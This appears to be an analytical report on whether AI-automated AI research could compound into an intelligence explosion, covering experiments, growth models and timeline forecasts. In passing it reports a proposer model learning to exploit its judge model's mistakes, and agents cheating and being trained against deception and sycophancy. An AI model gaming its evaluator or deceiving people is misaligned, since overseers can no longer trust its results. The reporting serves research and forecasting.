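AIDE², from the company Weco, goes a step further by rewriting the agent. The agent is Weco's earlier system, AIDE, which looks for better machine-learning programs by testing many candidates and refining the promising ones. An outer process rewrites AIDE and keeps the changes that do best with a fixed amount of testing, according to a company profile by AI Engineer. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports Weco's own claim that after eight days AIDE² had beaten a version that experts had tuned by hand for two years. The process changes the software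 around the language model, not the model's weights, and people decide what counts as a better result.

### Training a model to propose experiments

Software can prompt an agent to consider new strategies, but someone still has to recognise the promising ones. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise them. Their system, LM2LM, starts from a standard recipe for pre-training a small language model. A proposer model suggests one change to the recipe, such as a different network design or way of updating the weights. A second model writes the code, and a training run shows whether the change reduced the new model's prediction error.

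Reinforcement learning would normally require a training run for every suggestion. Lin and colleagues estimate that training one model with 486 million weights takes about 45 processor-hours. A modest programme with 100 updates, 32 research situations per update and eight suggestions per situation would produce 25,600 suggestions. Testing them all would take about 1.15 million processor-hours and cost more than $16 million.

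They therefore used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to predict how well each suggestion would work, based on records of real experiments. The proposer, a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, learned from these predictions. At three points during training, the researchers ran the suggestions GPT-6 Sol rated highest and added the results to the records. The process needed only 200 real training runs.

On new research situations with ordinary language models, the trained proposer's suggestions reduced prediction error by 0.017 bits per byte of text on average. GPT-6 Sol's own suggestions reduced it by 0.0065, and those of the untrained Qwen model increased it by 0.008. The trained proposer also did better on a family of models that the researchers had left out of its training. GPT-6 Sol seems to be better at judging such suggestions than at making them (a generation–verification gap), so a smaller model could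 learn from its judgements to make better suggestions than it does.

The regular checks against real runs were essential. When the researchers never updated GPT-6 Sol's records, its predictions got worse as the proposer learned to exploit their mistakes. Its accuracy at picking the better of two suggestions fell from 72% to 37%, below the 50% expected by chance. In one case it wrongly favoured a change to how one family of models updates its weights, and the share of suggestions for that family that included the change rose from 30% to 79%. In the system with regular checks, a few real runs exposed the mistake, and the share fell to 8%.

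LM2LM is the best evidence so far that a model can learn some research judgement from experimental records. But 39% of the changes it suggested for ordinary language models made them worse. It proposes one change at a time, towards a goal that people have set. Lin and colleagues didn't test whether it can run a whole research project, which would include deciding when to give up on an idea.

### Fixed scores and open questions

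Two studies with the same model show how much the kind of task matters. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to prompts designed to get round safety rules. The agents worked on one behaviour at a time and could use public tests to score their results for many of them.

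The agents significantly reduced the problems they targeted while largely preserving the models' general abilities. Their methods also produced improvements on tests the agents had not worked with, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a much less successful trial. The researchers took questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training. Agents using Opus 4.8 did all the engineering and wrote their own papers. The original authors reviewed these papers and rejected both. Another attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

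The agents used the same model in both studies, so a difference in basic ability is unlikely to explain the results. The agents in the first study probably did better because they were told which behaviour to correct and how to recognise success, and could measure their progress quickly. An agent with an open question has to decide which experiments would answer it and whether the results support the conclusion. Without a score to check against, it can spend a day on the wrong experiment without realising.

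The first study also used software designed for the task, while the second deliberately used general-purpose agents. Expert review of a paper is stricter than a test of a model, and authors may be hard to please when they review rival answers to their own questions. Two questions are far too few to estimate how often agents would fail at open research, but the trial does show that agents can do all the engineering and still fail.

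### What small models can show about frontier training

Most of these experiments use models with at most four billion weights and runs of about ten hours, but an agent that can build a working training process from scratch for a small model has many of the skills it would need for a large one. Weaknesses that appear in small experiments, such as cheating or ignoring good advice, could also appear in large ones unless developers correct them.

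Success at small scale is hard to extend to leading models. Training a leading model requires thousands of processors working together, and PostTrainBench uses only one. A method that helps a small model may also do nothing for a large one. The alignment agents' methods worked in models 4.7 times as large, which is encouraging, but leading models are much larger still.

Mistakes also cost much more at that scale. A wasted attempt on PostTrainBench costs at most about $30 in processor time, so an agent can afford to try 14 versions of the wrong idea. A company wouldn't let an agent do the same with a training run that takes months.

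Longer runs might give agents more opportunity to change strategy, but time alone doesn't seem to be enough. When Rank and colleagues gave agents 20 hours, the agents often stopped before using ten. At a company, a researcher could check on them every few hours and redirect them. Without that help, agents would have to decide when to change strategy on problems where a wrong choice may take weeks to affect any score.

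## Does each round of improvement make the next one larger?

Even if AI agents learned to choose strategies well and could run every step of AI research without people, progress might still slow down. Each round would give the agents better software, but the next improvement might be so much harder to find that even the better agents would need longer. Estimates disagree on whether progress would accelerate or fade. The most recent one suggests that the feedback from one round to the next is currently too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

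### How a loop can close and still fade

Forethought illustrates the problem with a toy example. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers make the software twice as efficient. The same computers can then run two AI systems, so research goes twice as fast. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second and third take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates when each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows when it takes more.

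The returns parameter, *r*, expresses this balance. Let *S* be the level of the software and *R* the total research done so far. The simple model has two parts:

*S* = *R*^*r*, and the speed of research is proportional to *S*.

To double *S*, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. But research goes twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

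| *r* | First three doublings, in months | Doublings in five years | When the model reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22 | 3.4 | Never |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 5 | Never |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | 6.8 | After 110 months |
| 3 | 12, 7.6, 4.8 | – | After 32 months |

When *r* is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, and the software level in the growth model becomes infinite at the end of that period. Real software would run into some other constraint first, so the growth model must have stopped being accurate by then.

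Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, but it can still be slow. With *r* at 1.2, the limit is still more than nine years away, and after five years the software is only about 3.5 times as good as it would be with steady doubling. The length of the first doubling matters just as much. Forethought guesses that full automation could cut it to one month, because AI companies would suddenly have far more researchers. With *r* at 0.7, progress would then slow down, but the software would still improve about thirtyfold within a year. With *r* at 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the same improvement would take about four years.

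### What past research suggests about *r*

Human researchers also face diminishing returns, so we can estimate *r* from their past work. If software efficiency doubles every 9 months while total research doubles every 12.6 months, *r* is 12.6/9 = 1.4. That is Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition, which compares the fall in computing power needed to train models between 2012 and 2022 with the number of people publishing in the field. Forethought collects this and several other estimates.

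| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (probably between 0.8 and 2.4) |
| Amount of data needed in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is especially rough. It is a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by the growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees, which was about 7% a year.

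Forethought then adjusts for what these studies leave out. They don't count improvements to post-training or to the software around a model, which might double *r*. They also measure how efficiently a model can do the same things, not whether it can do new ones, and new abilities might double *r* again. This gives a best guess for *r* of about 1 to 4. Forethought lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips and a software-only loop would not. It puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can do all AI research, the amount of hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene.

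The final range has 1 near its middle, and the adjustments, which are mostly judgement, are larger than the difference they are supposed to settle. The image-recognition estimate could also be below 1, and it uses the number of authors as a measure of research effort, although their average ability may have changed.

Even if *r* is above 1 when AI takes over the research, it can't stay there forever, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Forethought sees no reason to expect AI to reach that limit soon. By its estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 calculations in 30 years, and the largest training runs in early 2025 used close to 100 times as many. If AI could learn as efficiently as people, there would be a lot of room for improvement.

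### Scarce computing power and slow training

AI researchers learn mostly from experiments, and experiments need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments and other work. A million automated researchers with no extra chips might therefore spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

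Besides arguing that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, Forethought has several other replies. Researchers can learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could check each experiment for mistakes before running it and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. They could also concentrate on work that needs little computing power, such as improving prompts.

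These replies are weaker if useful experiments must grow with the models. An experiment the size of GPT-3 may reveal little about a model many generations later, and efficiency gains would then go into larger experiments rather than more of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pre-training efficiency has improved about 2.5 times a year at the scale of leading models but only 1.5 times a year at small scale. This suggests that some past gains depended on building larger models, which researchers with a fixed set of chips could do only by making training more efficient. An attempt to measure directly whether extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power was inconclusive, so the objection remains open.

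Training time is a separate problem, and AI systems would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten it. In Forethought's example, if training became 30 times as efficient, each run could take a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective computing power into the model.

Suppose the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before. The total time is then less than 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 months, however many runs there are. If each run takes 75% as long, the total is less than eight months. But software gains used to shorten training can't also make the models better, so the software has to improve fast enough for both. A rough model by Tom Davidson suggests that the need for training would make the period between full automation and superhuman AI up to three times as long.

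### How strong the feedback is now

Forethought asks what would happen once AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the feedback is today, while people still do much of the research.

More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. Each link in this loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities. Existing discoveries also have a direct effect, because they can make new ones easier or harder to find. Progress accelerates by itself if the loop's strength and this direct effect add up to more than 1.

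Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up the discovery of new algorithms by 0.2%. The total is 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9, which is below 1, so growth gradually slows. If the 0.2% rises to 0.3%, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up. A small change in how much AI helps researchers can therefore determine whether growth slows or speeds up.

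To use real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition so that three numbers, multiplied together, have to exceed 1:

- **The return to research** is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They estimate that both roughly triple each year, which gives a value of 1. This is essentially the returns parameter, *r*.
- **The response of capability to efficiency** is about 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points.
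- **The response of research to capability** is how much more research gets done for each extra point on the index. There is almost no direct evidence about it.

Given the first two numbers, the third has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to make research about 15% more productive. The seven points that come from tripling efficiency would then nearly triple research output, which is roughly what it takes to maintain the pace as improvements get harder to find.

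Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the third number using data from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers more productive. In the staff poll of March 2026, the estimated productivity gain was about fourfold. That is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

Even 9% may be too high, because the poll figure is probably an overestimate and making people faster doesn't increase the computing power that research also needs. The calculation is also rough, because the staff were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

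However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity had stayed flat for the first eight points and quadrupled over the last eight, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. With that figure, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% they calculate for Anthropic. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold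 in six months. If total research effort were growing fivefold a year, the threshold would be about 23%.

A reasonable best guess is therefore that feedback is not yet self-sustaining, but the data can't firmly establish this. That guess is consistent with Anthropic's finding that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress.

Revenue could strengthen the feedback further, because better models bring in money that pays for the chips and data used to build still better ones. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the software and economic loops add up. A software loop with a strength of 0.8 would fade by itself, but another 0.3 from the economic loops would take the total past 1. The economic loops are probably slower, since companies have to build data centres and find the electricity to run them.

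### The work that AI doesn't speed up

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, one of 14 common mistakes is "imagining AI research is just programming". Amdahl's law shows why this matters. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If 80% of research becomes 100 times as fast and the other 20% stays at the same speed, research as a whole becomes only about 4.8 times as fast (1/(0.2 + 0.008)).

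The law also shows how feedback can fade while AI keeps improving. Doubling the speed-up of AI's part from 100 to 200 times raises the overall speed-up from about 4.8 to 4.9, a gain of 2%. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, research has almost stopped responding to capability. The feedback recovers only if AI takes over some of the remaining work. With AI's part still sped up 100 times, raising its share of the work from 80% to 95% increases the overall speed-up from about 4.8 to 16.8.

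The same thing can happen inside the training process. Suppose training has two parts that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. A tenfold improvement to that part cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a period of real acceleration that ends when the unimproved part uses most of the computing power. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

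They expect the biggest gains where work is easy to check, so designing new kinds of model would likely be a bottleneck. Nathan Lambert's view that friction will keep progress steady depends partly on the same pattern.

An acceleration could also be narrow. The loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, so progress in fields such as law, medicine or management might not speed up at all. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. But they add that a narrow system might discover the kind of efficient learning algorithm that Davidson expects, which could quickly extend the progress to other fields.

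### How long each round takes

A new AI system has to exist before it can help build the next one, which the simple model leaves out by treating progress as continuous. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time each round of improvement takes the "generation time". He argues that this time largely determines whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote, a date when capability would become infinite.

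Economic models of an intelligence explosion often assume that

d*A*/d*t* = *k* *A*^*m*,

where *A* is the capability or efficiency of AI and *k* is a constant. If *m* is above 1, growth always approaches a vertical asymptote. Ord uses the letter *r* for this exponent, but it isn't the returns parameter. In the simple model of software and research, *m* = 2 − 1/*r*, so both numbers pass 1 together, and an *r* of 1.2 gives an *m* of about 1.17.

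The equation leaves out growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. For example, if the rate of growth is proportional to *A* log *A*, the doubling time keeps shrinking, but capability is finite at every future date. This could happen if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew. Ord considers this a narrow special case in continuous models.

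If each round takes the same amount of time but multiplies capability by more than the last, growth is faster than exponential. Suppose four successive rounds last six months each and multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. After two years, AI is 32,768 times as capable, and the doubling time has fallen from six months to about three weeks. Capability still doesn't become infinite by any given date, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before then, and each adds a finite amount.

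Growth can reach an asymptote only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into a finite time. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers running on the chips they design. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and the process reaches the asymptote after four years. This works only if the rounds shrink quickly enough. If they last 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and so on (12 divided by the number of the round), they become arbitrarily short, but their total length still grows without limit.

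Ord thinks generation times will probably reach a minimum. New chip-making technology can take decades to develop, and better pre-training takes months. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes if the model itself stayed the same.

Suppose that in the earlier example, with *r* at 1.2, each round doubles the software and takes at least three months. Progress follows the simple model for 12 doublings, or about 82 months. After that, the software keeps doubling every three months instead of accelerating towards a limit at 110 months. Ord finds a similar sequence plausible, in which growth starts at a human pace, speeds up as AI shortens the rounds, settles at a much faster steady rate, and finally levels off.

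Ord and Forethought disagree less than it may seem. Forethought's argument also requires training runs to keep getting shorter, and it expects physical limits to end the process. They differ mainly over how much weight to give the asymptote. Change could be fast even without one. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

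The analysis makes an explosion harder to recognise. If a measure of capability grew by 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive months, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but continuing the pattern would never produce an asymptote. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an asymptote without strong assumptions about what comes next. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues has the same limitation, since feedback that is self-sustaining this year may not be next year. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for training by reward.

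The choice of measure can also mislead. A system that never failed at the kinds of computer tasks METR tests, however long, could in principle have an infinite time horizon. It might still be poor at learning from little data or coming up with original ideas.

### The proposed "introspection threshold"

All these models treat compounding as a matter of quantities. In their July 2026 preprint, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose that it may also require introspection, an AI system's ability to form and use a sufficiently complete description of itself. They draw on the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. By analogy, they suggest that an AI system can sustain its own improvement only if it can introspect.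 They judge that current language models have only a partial version of this ability.

The mathematics behind the proposal is sound but proves less than the analogy suggests. Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that a computer program can obtain and use a complete description of itself. It doesn't show that today's models lack this ability in any way that matters, and Zhang and colleagues say their judgement of current models doesn't follow from the theorem alone. They also have no single measure of a model's complexity, so nobody can yet check how far a system is from the threshold.

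It is also unclear why an AI agent would need to introspect to build a better successor. Human researchers improve language models by reading the code, changing it and testing the result, without being able to describe their own brains. An AI agent with access to the same files could do this too. The threshold is a hypothesis about systems that modify themselves entirely from within, so it is weak evidence about whether AI-run research would compound.

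## When forecasters expect it to begin, and what they count as the start

Published forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, but forecasters are often predicting different events. Some ask when AI will do all the coding at an AI company, some when it will do all the research, and others when it will beat skilled professionals at every desk job. Someone could expect AI to take over coding in 2027 and desk jobs in general in 2050 without contradiction.

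### What each forecast dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tracks two milestones in AI research. An "automated coder" exists once the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates when the first milestone will be reached, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates when the second will be.

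Clark forecasts that a leading model will be able to train its own successor with no human involvement. OpenAI has a target date for its automated AI researcher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates when AI will complete research projects that take people months.

Two other sources give forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, roughly human-level ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey of experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records). The other source is Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts.

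| Who and when | Event | Forecast | Threshold it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | A leading model can train its successor alone | About 30% for 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | AI runs the research |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 | AI runs much of the research |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) | AI runs one part of the research |
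| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | AI runs the research |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | None directly |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI completes months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028 | AI runs parts of the research |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AGI | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | None directly |
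| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system" | August 2028 and October 2032 | None directly |

None of these forecasts gives a date for when each round of improvement starts making the next one larger. Chan and colleagues come closest to describing that point by defining an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They don't give a date for one, and they leave a precise, testable definition to future work.

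### Successors and research projects

Clark is forecasting when a model will be able to train its successor. A company could have such a model and still keep people in charge of the work, so the ability could arrive without an obvious change in the pace of progress. He expects a demonstration with a smaller model first, within a year or two of May 2026, because leading models are expensive and depend on the work of many people. If no leading model can train its successor by the end of 2028, he thinks that would mean current methods have a fundamental flaw that only human invention can fix.

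OpenAI's date is a goal with no probability attached. The company announced its "research intern" in September 2026, its target month, but defined it as a system whose work people still direct. Whether OpenAI meets its next target, an "automated AI researcher", will also depend on how much human direction the company's definition allows.

Chan's 21 co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Clark. They get their date by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. That length at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three.

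The projected date depends heavily on which doubling time continues. Suppose a three-month project takes a person 500 hours. In early 2026, leading models could complete about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, so they would need log₂(500/12), or about 5.4, more doublings. They would reach 500 hours in mid-2027 if each doubling took three months, around the end of 2027 if it took four, and in spring 2029 if it took the original seven. The estimate of mid-2028 therefore allows for some slowing of the recent trend. But METR's tasks have clear goals, unlike many research projects, and completing half of them is a low standard for a system working without supervision.

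The authors call these extrapolations tentative. They expect much more automation over the next few years, and write that even full automation in that time "should be taken seriously". They are also unsure that full automation would lead to an explosion. They cite estimates of the returns parameter between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, but in two of them the 90% range extends below 1, where progress would fade. They say there is little or no direct evidence about how much long training runs and hard-to-automate tasks would slow progress.

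The paper shows that people at rival companies and universities take the possibility seriously, but it adds less independent evidence than its author list may suggest. Clark and Tom Davidson had already published their own arguments, and its date is based on the same METR trend that other forecasters use.

### When AI takes over coding

In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of the automated coder partly from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that uplift minus 1, the extra speed due to AI, grows exponentially. If uplift is now *u*, doubles its excess over 1 every *d* months, and has to reach *U*, then

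months remaining = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for *u*, 5 months for *d* and 20 for *U*. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His overall median is six months earlier because he also gives weight to methods based on METR's task lengths and AI companies' revenue.

Disagreement about how much AI helps engineers today can move the date this calculation gives for the automated coder by more than two and a half years. The average estimate of uplift in an Anthropic staff survey was 4, which would put the automated coder's arrival in September 2027. A METR study measured only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, would move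 the date to spring 2030.

Each of the three forecasters was also very uncertain. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland gave the same probabilities for June 2027 and October 2070. All of these dates are conditional on companies moving as fast as is technically possible, so a delay caused by a pause in development would not prove the forecasts wrong.

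### The November update

Before November, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The main reason is a new METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speedup due to AI.

They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which matches 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Speeding up overall progress by this much requires far more than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power. The speed-up is still below the sustained doubling that Anthropic looked for and did not find, so the two assessments are compatible.

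METR would not be surprised if the true overall figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The same conversion gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.2 to 2.4. At the low end, most of the reason for the new forecast would disappear.

The group used several methods to turn the estimate into a date:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
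- Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Extending the speed-up that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Running the group's full model, and keeping only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, gives a median of February 2027. The date is later if the simulations also have to match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

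The dates agree fairly well, but nearly all of the evidence concerns one company, Anthropic, and some of it comes from the company's own staff. An error in measuring the company's progress could affect several of the methods at once. The last method also keeps only futures that the model had rated very unlikely. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Whatever made the model wrong about 2026 could also make it wrong about 2027. The group published quickly, describes its analysis of the model's failure as highly preliminary, and asks readers to point out mistakes.

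### Forecasts of general intelligence

The Forecasting Research Institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. If one person held both of the experts' median views, that person would give AGI about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%).

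This doesn't directly contradict a forecast of automated AI research in 2027. An AI system could run a laboratory's experiments and still be worse than a good lawyer or manager, as Reed expects. The conflict is with forecasters who expect AI to spread quickly from research to everything else. The AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, which is very hard to reconcile with the experts' median.

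About 1,800 people contributed to the earlier Metaculus date and about 1,900 to the later one. The four-year gap between these two forecasts of "general" AI, made in the same month, shows how much the date can depend on the definition.

### What 25 researchers said

Twenty-five AI researchers gave interviews in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research. Nine worked at universities, seven at leading AI companies, three elsewhere in industry and two at non-profits. The other four had previously worked at leading AI companies. The group included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley.

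Twenty of the 25 interviewees described automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mainly because it would speed up the other risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. Academics more often thought it would need a conceptual breakthrough, especially in choosing research ideas. Company researchers said they discussed the subject regularly at work, while some academics said raising it could damage their reputations. Each group has reasons to be biased. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which also have a financial incentive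 to exaggerate. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism.

The interviews are useful for the reasoning participants gave, but the percentages don't describe the field. The interviewers chose the participants and deliberately included some with unusual views. Even in a random sample of 25, a figure of 80% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. One person also devised the categories for the answers. The interviews took place before the coding agents of 2026, so some participants may have changed their minds.

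Seventeen of the 25 expected that companies would increasingly keep their most capable research systems for internal use. If they are right, AI could take over much of the research before outsiders know about it, and people could disagree for some time about whether a forecast had come true.

### Forecasts that have already missed

Forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had gone about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. They later raised the figure to about 75%, and by August the group put it at 70–90%.

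The AI Futures Project overcorrected in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full coding automation about three to five years later than its previous model had, partly because the group expected less help from AI along the way. News reports followed, such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which reported forecasts of the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence.

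By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also shortened the tasks that an automated coder would need to complete reliably, from three years of human work to one. If task length doubles every four months, as he estimates, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

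If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the August forecast was also too slow, and AI's contribution to the pace of progress is now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario would then have overestimated measurable progress in 2025 but expected AI to speed up research later than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute also says that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. That is a reason to expect the median forecast for AGI to move earlier, but good test scores don't establish how soon AI will match professionals in every occupation.

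AI systems have also passed some of the milestones that interviewees proposed in 2025. One interviewee said it would be a meaningful sign if an AI system trained a model with seven billion weights with very little human help. A-Evolve-Training has since run the post-training of a model more than four times that size, though people supplied the pre-trained model and the goal. Another milestone, a tenfold increase in researchers' productivity, is still well above what Anthropic's staff report.

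### The date nobody gives

None of these forecasts covers Schaul's tipping point, when AI will supply most of the material and judgments that models learn from. One interviewee described something similar, a "bootstrapping level" at which a model can evaluate and rank its own answers well enough that human time stops limiting progress, but gave no date for it.

One reason may be that nobody could check such a forecast without deciding whether to count the human text used in pre-training. Companies also don't publish the breakdown, but they do report how much code AI writes and how many research tasks it leads, so forecasters extend those trends.

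A better question would be how much a new model's improvement depends on new human material. A company could train two versions from the same base model, one with everything it normally uses and one without any new human examples, labels or grading rules. If the second version improved on the previous model by more than half as much as the first did, AI would have supplied most of the gain from post-training. Companies could run this test on small models now, and the result would clearly show whether a forecast was right.
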